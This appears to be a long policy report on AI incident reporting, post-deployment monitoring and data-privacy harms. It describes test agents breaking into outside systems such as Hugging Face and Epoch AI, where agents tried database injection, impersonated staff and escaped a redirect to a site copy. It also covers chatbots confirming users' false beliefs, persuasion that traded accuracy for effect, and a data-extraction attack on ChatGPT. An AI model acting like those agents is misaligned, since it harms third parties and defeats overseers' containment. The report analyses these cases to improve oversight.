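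Unrelated complaints can also hide a real danger. Suppose a billing error brings in 350 complaints about the dangerous version of PillPal, the one with 20 missing warnings. The value of b rises from 30 to 380, and missing warnings drop to 5 per cent of the app's reports. The ratio falls to 1.25, low enough for analysts to overlook the problem, even though the 20 patients are in as much danger as before.

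The ratio also fails to detect a product that is bad in every respect. If PillPal caused ten times as many problems of every kind, a and b would both rise tenfold and the ratio would not change.

To compare risks, analysts need to know how often people use each product. Suppose one app has 20 reports of missing warnings from 2 million conversations, while another has 5 reports from 50,000. The first app has more reports, but its rate is one per 100,000 conversations, against one per 10,000 for the second. Comparing these rates assumes that both groups of users are equally likely to report a failure. If the first app's users report one failure in 50 and the second app's users report one in two, the actual totals are 1,000 and 10 failures. The first app then has the higher failure rate, at one in 2,000 conversations compared with one in 5,000 for the second.

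Gailmard and colleagues list this missing count among the unsolved problems of their proposal. They would want figures on how widely each model is deployed and how often people make particular kinds of request. Companies hold those figures, and analysts would have to estimate them if the reporting duty didn't cover them.

Public databases of AI incidents have the same weakness, but more severely. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022. OpenAI alone had disclosed 53 cases in which its agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. Someone compiling a database might reasonably count those 53 cases as one incident, but the total would then be a very poor measure of how often agents misbehave.

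### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation without enough safeguards to contain the models. Its agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four of the company's own, including one in which a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The UK institute's agents also took unauthorised action against real targets in July 2026.

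If every developer and tester had been obliged to report unauthorised entry into an outside system, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach to an incident body. OpenAI could have described the test, the model and the failed isolation, and Hugging Face could have filed its own report on which systems the agents reached. The body could then have asked every other developer, the same day, to search its logs for test agents that had contacted real addresses. Developers did find more cases once the first became known, so a prompt request would probably have brought in several further reports within weeks.

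Mandatory reporting is much less useful when nobody is looking for incidents. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks complained that an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal and it took months for anyone to detect and disclose this. Baker argued that mandatory reporting will achieve little unless companies also monitor their agents as they run. Her employer sells security products, but she is right about the deadlines. A 24-hour deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident does nothing about a company that stays unaware for months.

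The Hugging Face case did get an outside investigation, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published in August. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, thinks investigations like this produced concrete lessons but were voluntary and too limited in scope, which left important questions open. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned about the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, and GovAI reasonably concludes that those laws have gaps.

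A near miss in October shows how much voluntary reporting can reveal. Trajectory Labs, an evaluation firm, gave frontier agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for benchmark answers that did not exist. They probed for hidden pages, tried to inject commands into the site's database and posed as real members of Epoch's staff. Trajectory then redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they recognised it as a copy and twice got back to the real one.

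Nobody was harmed and no law required a report, yet both organisations published accounts on 13 November. Trajectory's account described a lapse in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers get informed consent beforehand, monitor the agents during the test and report fully afterwards. In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) takes this as a sign that private bodies will build up AI's safety record before governments do, much as insurers did for ships and electrical goods. In Neely's view, each organisation behaved well because it knew the other would publish.

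Neely admits that two reports are limited evidence. Epoch is also an unusual victim because it studies AI and routinely publishes. If an agent searched a small firm's server, the firm might never find out, and the tester would then have no such reason to report the incident.

### Reporting duties in force and proposed

Europe and the United States have laws on AI incidents, and more are coming. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

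| Scheme | Who reports what | Deadline | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of models with "systemic risk" report serious incidents | Without undue delay; a code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers report "critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
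| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers report safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
| US House bill on AI flaws | Anyone may report vulnerabilities and flaws | None | A programme at NIST | Through committee in June 2026; not law |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Regulated organisations report significant cyber incidents | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 for a full report | The relevant regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre | Still before Parliament |
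| UK plans for AI near misses | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Announced October 2026 |

The Hugging Face breach tested the two laws already in force, one in the EU and one in California. OpenAI notified the EU authorities. GovAI notes that California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. This fits the wording of California's law, SB 53, under which the theft of a model or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is physically injured. Other harm counts if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. A model that deceives its developer can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

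A threshold that high defeats much of the purpose, because the state would find out about an incident that killed 50 people even if nobody had to report it. Gailmard and colleagues also want a short mandatory list, but theirs covers security breaches and malicious behaviour regardless of the damage, so it would have included the Hugging Face breach. It seems better, at least for agents, to define severity by what the system did than by how much damage it caused, because an agent that enters a stranger's network and leaves it intact has shown the same failing as one that wrecks it.

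The EU's definition is wider, covering serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Its response to incidents is less satisfactory because, according to GovAI, it does not require an independent outside investigation. A separate part of the AI Act directs reports about "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and medical devices, to national market authorities. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules.

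New York's law follows California's in many respects but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. In a memo responding to the state's new regulation, Matias and Zhang argue that laws on frontier developers cover too little. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. By early 2026, people had also released hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the agents people downloaded were meant for unconstrained environments. If an open model or agent does damage, there may be no frontier developer to report it. Matias and Zhang therefore want independent reporting on open models and agents. This would have to rely on victims, researchers and the companies that deploy these systems.

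The House bill deals with flaws, which are weaknesses found in a system, whether or not they have led to an incident. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* lists it among the bills the committee approved, and it met no recorded opposition there. Software security offers a close precedent. After the Morris worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, the US defence research agency and Carnegie Mellon University set up a centre where people could report flaws, and it has coordinated the repair of thousands. Reporting is voluntary and reporters get no special legal protection, but software companies usually want to know about their flaws. The bill would also put the register in the same agency as the US AI centre, so it is the closest on the list to an AI safety institute collecting reports.

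Britain's plans are the least settled. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would be a general law on the security of essential services and the firms that support them. It would extend reporting to significant incidents that compromise a system without immediately interrupting the service, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Data centres and some technology suppliers would also have to tell affected customers. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December.

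An opposition spokesman, Ben Spencer, tried to bring AI into the bill in February. His amendment would have required reports to state whether an incident involved a kind of machine-learning failure new to the sector, including near misses, where somebody had prevented the impact (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). The government took up a similar idea in October, when Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how to identify and report near misses and how to learn from AI incidents. A government amendment followed on 19 October, but Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and consultation with industry are still to come.

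Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the amendment gives ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies and test their models, after very little debate. Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and Smith cites GovAI research in which developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in the UK compared with the US. This argument is about inspection and regulation in general, and a duty to submit a report within 72 hours is a much lighter burden on a foreign developer, especially one that already has to send a similar report to Brussels.

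### Responding to an agent that is still running

In October, Narayan announced a second piece of work, on what the government should do when AI agents cause serious harm. The plans are being drawn up by the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which includes the minister for cyber security. The plans have to cover how to find out quickly what has gone wrong, contain it and help the people affected. The reason for a special plan, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), is that a major agent incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

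Containment depends on who is running the model. If an agent runs on a developer's own computers, the developer can stop it, cancel its passwords and preserve its logs. Responders mainly need a phone number where they can reach the developer day or night. Richard Wainwright of the software company Okta wants the bill to also consider kill switches. But nobody has a kill switch for a downloaded model like those in the Toronto worm. Defenders would have to block it and repair the weaknesses it used, machine by machine, as they do with other malicious software.

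So the work of responding falls mostly to the cyber agency. The institute can tell the agency which tools the model uses well, how it behaves when blocked, and whether it is likely to notice an attempt to contain it. Ordinary responders might not expect agents to recognise that a website is a copy, as the Trajectory agents did.

### Who should receive the reports

For break-ins, the cyber agency is the obvious choice. Victims of hacking already call it, and it would receive notifications under the British bill anyway. The American equivalent, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has shown that such a body can use information to get weaknesses repaired on a large scale. Gailmard and colleagues report that a pilot scheme it began in 2022 warned more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems, and that over 3 million weaknesses were repaired as a result. But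 a cyber agency could not help the patient on warfarin, because nobody attacked the app and it worked as its designers intended.

That case belongs with the medicines regulator, which understands the danger and may be able to take the app off the market. But if one model omits important warnings in a medicines app, a bank's helpline and a benefits service, each regulator receives only one odd report and files it. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes this weakness in Britain, where many regulators deal with some AI harms but none coordinates the whole. Merging regulators risks losing their expertise in each sector. An amendment published by the UK Parliament would replace the cyber bill's several regulators with a single Office for Cyber Resilience, but even its sponsor wanted ministers to explain first how the office would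 keep that expertise.

An AI safety institute could track incidents across sectors, and it has skills that other bodies lack. Its staff can run the same model again, reproduce the failure and turn it into a test for the next release. Its lack of powers may also help, since people talk more freely to a body that can't punish them, as pilots do to NASA. But pilots trust NASA's scheme partly because the FAA has agreed to waive penalties. An institute could not promise that by itself, and companies would have little reason to report their failures to it unless regulators or Parliament agreed to waive penalties too.

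The institute also has conflicts of interest. It depends on developers for access, which could make it slow to publish something embarrassing about them. In July its own tests caused an incident. It published an account, but an organisation should not be the only judge of its own accident. An independent investigator would be better placed to examine incidents the institute caused, and those where it had tested the model and missed the fault. Whether this justifies a permanent new body depends on how often such cases arise, because its staff would have to come from the same small pool of specialists.

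It is probably best to let people report incidents where they already do, with security breaches going to the cyber agency and injuries or unfair decisions going to the regulator for the field. These bodies could all use one form and be legally required to send the institute a copy of every report that involves a general-purpose model. The institute would look for patterns, reproduce the serious failures and warn developers, without having to handle calls from the public. Gailmard and colleagues propose something similar for the United States, where a central AI office or a joint team would coordinate reports across agencies. Britain has already brought its cyber centre and its institute together to plan for incidents involving AI agents, but it has not decided which of them, if either, will receive reports of near misses.

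## Measuring how AI is used and what it does to people

Some effects of AI are hard to see in single cases, so someone has to measure large numbers of people over time. For example, a patient on warfarin who used to ring the pharmacy with questions might stop after getting a medicines app, and nobody would file an incident report about that. If a million patients do the same, pharmacists may lose touch with the people most at risk, yet the change would have no specific date or obvious victim. Measurement over time is also needed to tell whether people are coming to rely on chatbots for comfort, changing their politics, learning less at school or getting worse answers than their neighbours.

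If ministers want to know whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier, four sources of evidence could help. A developer's usage logs show how many people talk to its chatbot about loneliness, and what it replies. A population survey also covers people who never use a chatbot. It may show that users are lonelier, but that may be because lonely people seek chatbots out. A randomised experiment avoids that problem by choosing at random which volunteers get the chatbot. A field study then tests whether the effect appears in a real service, such as a council's scheme for isolated pensioners.

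### What usage logs show

Reading millions of private conversations would be slow and intrusive, so developers use AI models to label them. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, automatic filters removed phone numbers, email addresses and other identifying details before the researchers received the data. Models then labelled the conversations, and the researchers analysed only the labels and some simple measurements, such as sentence length. They published figures only for groups of more than 200 users.

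*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach to study 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leaves users with false beliefs, replaces their moral judgement or leads them to act against their own values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages with instructions on when to send them, and users appeared to send them unchanged.

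Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Even so, at a rate of one in a thousand, a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day would have 10,000 such cases daily. Rates were much higher when people discussed relationships or their personal lives. Users also gave the riskier conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average, so a company that tracked only satisfaction could mistake a growing problem for an improvement.

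Sharma and colleagues usually could measure only the potential for harm, because they analysed each conversation separately to protect privacy and couldn't see what the user did next. They did find some users who came back to say they regretted sending a message Claude had written. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have changed, or different people may have started sending ratings.

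Labelling errors are also a problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a harmful pattern occurs in one conversation in 1,000, and the labelling model catches 90 per cent of the real cases but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it correctly flags 900 and wrongly flags 9,990. The developer would report a rate of about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the true figure. Somebody has to read a sample of the flagged conversations to discover the mistake, and an outsider with only the published totals can't do that.

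OpenAI publishes broader figures on what people use ChatGPT for. The October 2026 release, *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work*, covers 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the figures leave out company accounts and the coding tool Codex, so they probably understate business and technical use. OpenAI also breaks usage down by age and by whether a user's first name is typically masculine or feminine. These breakdowns show what each group uses ChatGPT for, but not whether it answers every group equally well.

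Chat logs are also a poor guide to people's jobs. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that measures based on logs put too many conversations into generic activities common to many occupations. For example, a nurse and a solicitor who each ask for a shorter letter may look identical in the logs. Bick and colleagues instead surveyed a representative sample of American workers about their occupations and tasks. One of them, David Deming, also helped compile OpenAI's figures, so he is not hostile to usage data.

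### What people report about emotional use

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known British figures on emotional use of AI. The research team, which included several people from the AI Security Institute, surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8 per cent weekly and 4 per cent daily. Most of these users relied on general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and few used products designed for companionship, so monitoring only companion apps would miss most of this use.

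The 33 per cent has a margin of error of about two percentage points, but recruitment may have introduced a larger error. Although the sample matched the census, everyone in it had joined a study that involved talking to an AI, and people who dislike chatbots were probably less willing to join. Only about 80 people, or 4 per cent, used AI daily, which is too few to say much about the group most likely to become dependent.

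Heavy users are easier to find online, but they are not typical. The AI Security Institute studied a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a companion service. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual rate of about 33 an hour. Many people described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. People untroubled by an outage have little reason to post about it, so the forum can't show how common such reactions are.

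Interviews can suggest why people become attached to an AI. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that said they needed them, called the relationship irreplaceable and pressed them to keep talking. Some users felt responsible for the companion's wellbeing. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. Such accounts leave it unclear whether people became isolated because of the companion or turned to it because they were already isolated, which is why Kirk and colleagues followed their survey with an experiment.

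### A month with a friendly chatbot

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the 2,028 adults to five versions of the same open model, Llama-3.1-70B. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm, with jokes, simulated emotions and signs of personal interest in the user. The researchers produced them by adjusting the model's internal calculations by a different fixed amount for each version. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics. In all, 89 per cent completed the study.

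On the first day, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. But users of the warm versions showed more attachment. They reported about 6 points more sadness on average when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. The moderately warm version had the strongest effects, while the warmest put some people off.

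Over time, about 23 per cent of participants liked the chatbot less but felt more distress at parting from it. The researchers treat this pattern as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person developed the pattern, an increase of about four percentage points. Among those who also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one more for every 11.

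The warm versions had no measurable effect on loneliness, depression or general wellbeing over the month. People who discussed their feelings ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, though the emotional conversations did not necessarily cause harm. A separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot only once ended the month with about the same emotional health as those who discussed their feelings, and worse than those who discussed politics. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random.

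These results come from ordinary adults who used a model that is small by current standards for one month. A teenager in crisis who talks to a companion for hours each night might react very differently, and it would be unethical to assign a teenager to do that for an experiment. The experiment does show that developers' usual tests can be misleading. Developers often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, and a warm chatbot seems more appealing in one conversation than over many.

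### Persuasion

The UK institute has also run some of the largest experiments on political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three of these experiments, with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models that the researchers had told to argue for a particular side, and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. The persuasive effect is the difference between these participants' average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

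The average effect was 9.4 points. Conversations with two OpenAI models shifted people's views 41 and 52 per cent more than written messages from the same models. A month after talking to one of them, people retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4 points.

Giving the model personal information about the participant made it surprisingly little more persuasive, adding less than one point. Telling it to use plenty of facts and evidence worked much better but made its claims less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to use information, against 78 per cent with other instructions. The researchers also trained a small open model to choose persuasive replies, and it was as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. A campaign could run such a model on its own computers, and no developer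 would have a record of what it told voters.

A change of opinion matters less if people don't act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as voting reform and child poverty. Before deciding, most talked for about seven minutes to a model instructed to persuade them, while a control group discussed a neutral topic. A signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address on the petition site. The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The models, strategies and some of the petitions changed between experiments, so the larger effect in the second does not show that AI became that much more persuasive.

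The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the weakest of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Most of the effect on signing came from people who already sympathised with the cause. An institute that measured only opinions could therefore give ministers the wrong advice about which models or methods to worry about.

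Both studies paid people to take part, so it is uncertain how many voters would choose to spend seven minutes with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. An AI Security Institute survey of nearly 2,500 British voters did find that 32 per cent of chatbot users, equivalent to 13 per cent of eligible voters, had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In the institute's related trials, people who looked up political issues with AI learned about as much as people who searched the web, and neither method made them believe more misinformation. However, these people were asking their own questions, and nobody had instructed the models to persuade them.

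### Work, schools and public services

AI's effects on work look quite different when researchers measure tasks than when they measure whole firms. In *AI and the future of work*, a pilot study the UK AI Security Institute published in February 2026, 500 people did typical office tasks, some with an AI model and some without. Those with AI scored 25 per cent higher for quality on average, but did not finish significantly faster. The effects varied widely between tasks. When people had to explain information to others, AI cut the time by 42 per cent without improving quality, and it gave no significant benefit on a planning task.

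*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Firms can use AI without seeing these effects because an employee who writes a better memo may not sell more or take on extra work. In Denmark, researchers matched workers' reported AI use to anonymised employment records and found modest returns. One of them, Humlum, said that employees have little room to ask for more work where managers don't encourage AI use, according to Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns*.

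Field studies can show whether a gain on a task reaches the people a service is for. Suppose a benefits agency gives an AI assistant to 20 of its 40 offices, chosen at random. Over six months, wrong decisions fall from 8 to 6 per cent in those offices. They also fall from 8 to 7 per cent in the other 20, perhaps because of a simpler application form. The assistant's effect is therefore one percentage point:

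(8 − 6) − (8 − 7) = 1

The agency could then check whether everyone benefits. An assistant that answers 90 per cent of questions correctly overall might be right 92 per cent of the time for fluent English speakers but only 72 per cent for the tenth of claimants who are less fluent. The overall figure stays high because the second group is small. To find the gap, the agency needs to know how fluent each claimant is and what the correct answers were, which a chatbot company usually doesn't know.

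Schools need the same kind of trial. A company might learn from its logs that pupils ask a chatbot for help with essays every evening, but not whether they are learning to write. Researchers could give the chatbot to randomly chosen classes, then test all the pupils without it at the end of the year. If the classes with the chatbot did better homework but scored worse on the test, that would suggest the chatbot was harming their learning, which the pupils and the company might not otherwise notice.

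### Who holds the data

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides the information a government would need into three kinds. This information is scattered because one company may develop a model, another host it and others build apps with it.

| Information | Who usually has it | What an institute could ask for | Main difficulty |
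|---|---|---|---|
| How widely organisations use a model | The company that hosts it | Volume of use by industry or region | Competitors could learn where the market is |
| How people use an app | The app's developer | Share of requests for purposes such as therapy or screening CVs | Users expect privacy |
| Effects on people | No single holder | Surveys, employment figures, incident reports | Linking the effect to the use of AI |

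Stein and colleagues want governments to connect data on how AI is used with data on how it affects people. Usage figures might show, for example, that employers across an industry rely on the same few systems to screen CVs. One biased system could then shut the same applicants out of many jobs, so a government with those figures could check the widely used systems first.

The easiest way for an institute to get the data is to ask AI developers for aggregated totals, like those payment companies already send to Britain's Office for National Statistics. The British and American institutes could also extend their voluntary testing agreements to cover data from after release. But companies on good terms with the government might supply the most, as Stein and colleagues warn, and the data would then be unrepresentative. Legislation would avoid this problem, and Stein and colleagues suggest the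 Digital Economy Act 2017 as a model, since it lets the statistics office compel businesses to provide particular data.

Researchers can sometimes get usage data without going through the AI companies. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT or Gemini histories that people agreed to share, for payment, through a data firm called Measure Protocol. The AI Security Institute has used public listings to classify more than 1,000 finance tools published for AI agents. By July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. The listings show what agents could do, but not how often anyone used the tools.

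None of these methods works well for open models. When people run these models on their own machines, no company holds the logs, so an institute would have to rely on surveys or on volunteers who share their conversations.

### The proposals for a public monitor

NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023), which appeared within weeks of the first institutes, suggested that the new US institute develop an "AI observatory". NAIAC is the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the US President. Full-time staff and a rotating group of nominated experts would decide what the observatory monitored, how and how often. They would follow changes in how people use AI as well as technical advances. The committee also wanted the United States to lead in measuring AI's effects on society, including on marginalised communities.

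NAIAC mentioned the observatory only as one item in a list of suggestions and did not explain how it would get data from companies. It was more specific about resources, saying the institute needed "hard funding" for full-time researchers, computing and support staff because the volunteers in its consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups should not be solely responsible for its most important work. The US centre's current task list does not mention societal effects, so an observatory would need a new mandate as well as money.

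Stein and colleagues fill in much of what NAIAC left out. They propose that governments start with a few specific requests, hire people to analyse the answers and revise the requests based on what proves useful. They also want governments to support technical tools for monitoring, such as watermarks in AI output and identifiers that show when someone is dealing with an agent and which developer is accountable for it. As evidence that monitoring works, they cite drugs, transport and other industries, where they judge it to have been at least partly effective.

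### Objections to giving an institute the job

Monitoring may not establish what AI causes, because chatbot users may differ from other people in many ways, and wages or loneliness may change for reasons unrelated to AI. An institute can reduce this problem by using logs to decide which experiments to run. For example, Claude sometimes writes people's personal messages for them, so researchers could randomly assign some users a version that first asks what they want to say, and later ask both groups whether they regret what they sent. Researchers can't randomly assign a country to have chatbots during an election, so for effects on that scale an institute would have to combine weaker evidence and say how uncertain its conclusions are.

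Dependence on company data is harder to avoid. Developers choose what to count and may stop publishing when the figures become embarrassing. Anthropic deserves some credit for releasing an unflattering analysis of its own product, but readers can't tell from it whether ChatGPT is better or worse. An institute has the technical staff to write common definitions, ask each developer to apply them to its logs and check a sample of the labels. But it could not make a reluctant company take part without legal powers, and it might hesitate to criticise companies whose models it also needs for testing.

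Privacy is the most serious objection to this monitoring. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and some would stop if they thought the government was reading. The institute's work with the Home Office on criminal misuse would not reassure them. The institute can do most of the monitoring without collecting conversations, because the companies can run the analysis and send only totals for large groups. When inspectors need to check labels, they could use conversations from people who have agreed to share them. Even then, removing names is not enough, since someone who mentions a rare disease and a small village may be easy to identify. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) investigates what AI systems can infer about people from donated histories without identifying details, and it excludes caste from the analysis as too sensitive. A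 law that barred officials from using monitoring data to investigate individuals would protect users better than a promise from the institute.

Statistical offices already collect some of this data. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about their use of AI, and *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) maps what the federal government collects on AI in the workplace. These offices have large samples, long experience of handling confidential data and, in Britain, the power to require answers. An institute would do better to supply questions for their surveys than to build a second survey service. It should concentrate on experiments with AI models and on checking developers' log analysis, where statisticians would need its help. Departments that run schools or benefits offices should lead the field studies, since they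 hold the records of what happened to people.

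## Preventing and reducing harm from personal and biased data

Companies need people's data to build AI systems as well as to monitor them, and they can harm people with it before anyone uses the product. Suppose the maker of the medicines app trains the app's model on messages that patients sent to an HIV clinic. The company may have had no right to the messages. The model may later repeat one of them to a stranger, or help someone work out who attended the clinic. If most of the patients were men, the app may also give women worse advice. Fixing one of these problems often does nothing to fix the others.

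### Where data does harm

The earliest harm comes from collecting data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company needs a lawful basis for using personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. AI agents make this basis harder to establish, because an agent with access to someone's inbox also reads messages from people who don't know about the agent. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), several companies had planned to train models on private messages that people's agents could access. The commission told them this would break the law, and they promised not to do it.

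Models can also memorise training data and reveal it. Britain's data authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has warned that such data may include passwords and email signatures, which could help someone break into other systems (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*).

Even a model that has memorised nothing about a person can infer private facts. In 2023, Staab and colleagues asked GPT-4 to guess Reddit users' personal details, such as home city, sex and income, from their comments. Its first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time.

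Some systems produce false or intimate content about real people. A chatbot might say that a named teacher has a criminal record, or an image generator might produce a fake nude of a classmate. In *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada ruled that Canada's privacy law for businesses covers invented content. A fake image of an identifiable person is still that person's personal information, even if nothing in it is true.

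Finally, a system may work badly for people who are poorly represented in its data. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. This gap would have existed even if the companies had the right to use every photograph.

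An institute could measure something about each of these harms, though the result would rarely settle the matter.

| Harm | What an institute could measure | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful collection | How much of a dataset sample consists of private messages, health records or children's photos | Whether the company had a lawful basis |
| Revealed training data | How often the model reproduces text it trained on | Whether a cleverer attack would get more |
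| Inferred private facts | How often the model correctly guesses volunteers' age, home town or illness | Who would use the guesses, and for what |
| False or intimate content | How often forbidden requests get past the safeguards | How many people make such requests |
| Poor results for some groups | Error rates for each group | How large a gap the law should allow |

### Getting training data back out

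A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and it memorises some passages in the process. To find out how many, testers give the model the openings of passages from its training data and count how often it reproduces the rest word for word. They also test it on passages it has never seen, because a good model can guess some text, such as the standard wording of a cookie notice, without having memorised it.

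Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about a thousand times as often as a passage that appeared once. By deleting duplicates, developers can therefore remove much of the risk that a model will reproduce personal data.

Testers without the training data can collect a lot of a model's output and search the web for matches. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this with ChatGPT in 2023. The chatbot seemed to reveal very little training data in ordinary conversation, but they found an odd request that made it stop behaving like a chatbot and give out training data 150 times as often. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. A tester who asked only ordinary questions would have reported that the model was fairly safe, so a low extraction rate means little unless the testers also say how hard they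 tried to extract data.

### Finding out who was in the data

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models tend to be slightly more confident about text they have trained on. The attacker can measure the model's confidence in a record, compare it with that of similar models trained without the record, and guess that the record was in the data if the difference is large. This might not matter for a list of supermarket customers, but for the HIV clinic, knowing that someone's messages were in the data reveals that the person was a patient.

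Suppose the data included messages from 5,000 patients, and an attacker has those messages as well as messages from 5,000 people who never attended the clinic. The attacker could use a broad method that flags many people or a narrow one that flags only the clearest cases.

| | Broad method | Narrow method |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged, out of 5,000 | 3,000 (60%) | 100 (2%) |
| Other people flagged, out of 5,000 | 2,000 (40%) | 5 (0.1%) |
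| Average accuracy | 60% | 51% |
| Share of flagged people who are patients | 60% | 95% |

The narrow method gives an attacker a list of 105 people, 100 of whom attended the clinic. The broad method gives a list of 5,000 people, 2,000 of whom did not attend, which would be of little use to a blackmailer. Yet the narrow method's average accuracy is 51 per cent, hardly better than tossing a coin, and a company could cite that figure as proof that its model protects privacy.

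The share of patients flagged is the true positive rate, and the share of other people flagged is the false positive rate. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers should report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, because this figure shows whether an attacker can identify anyone with confidence. An institute that tests for data leaks should do the same.

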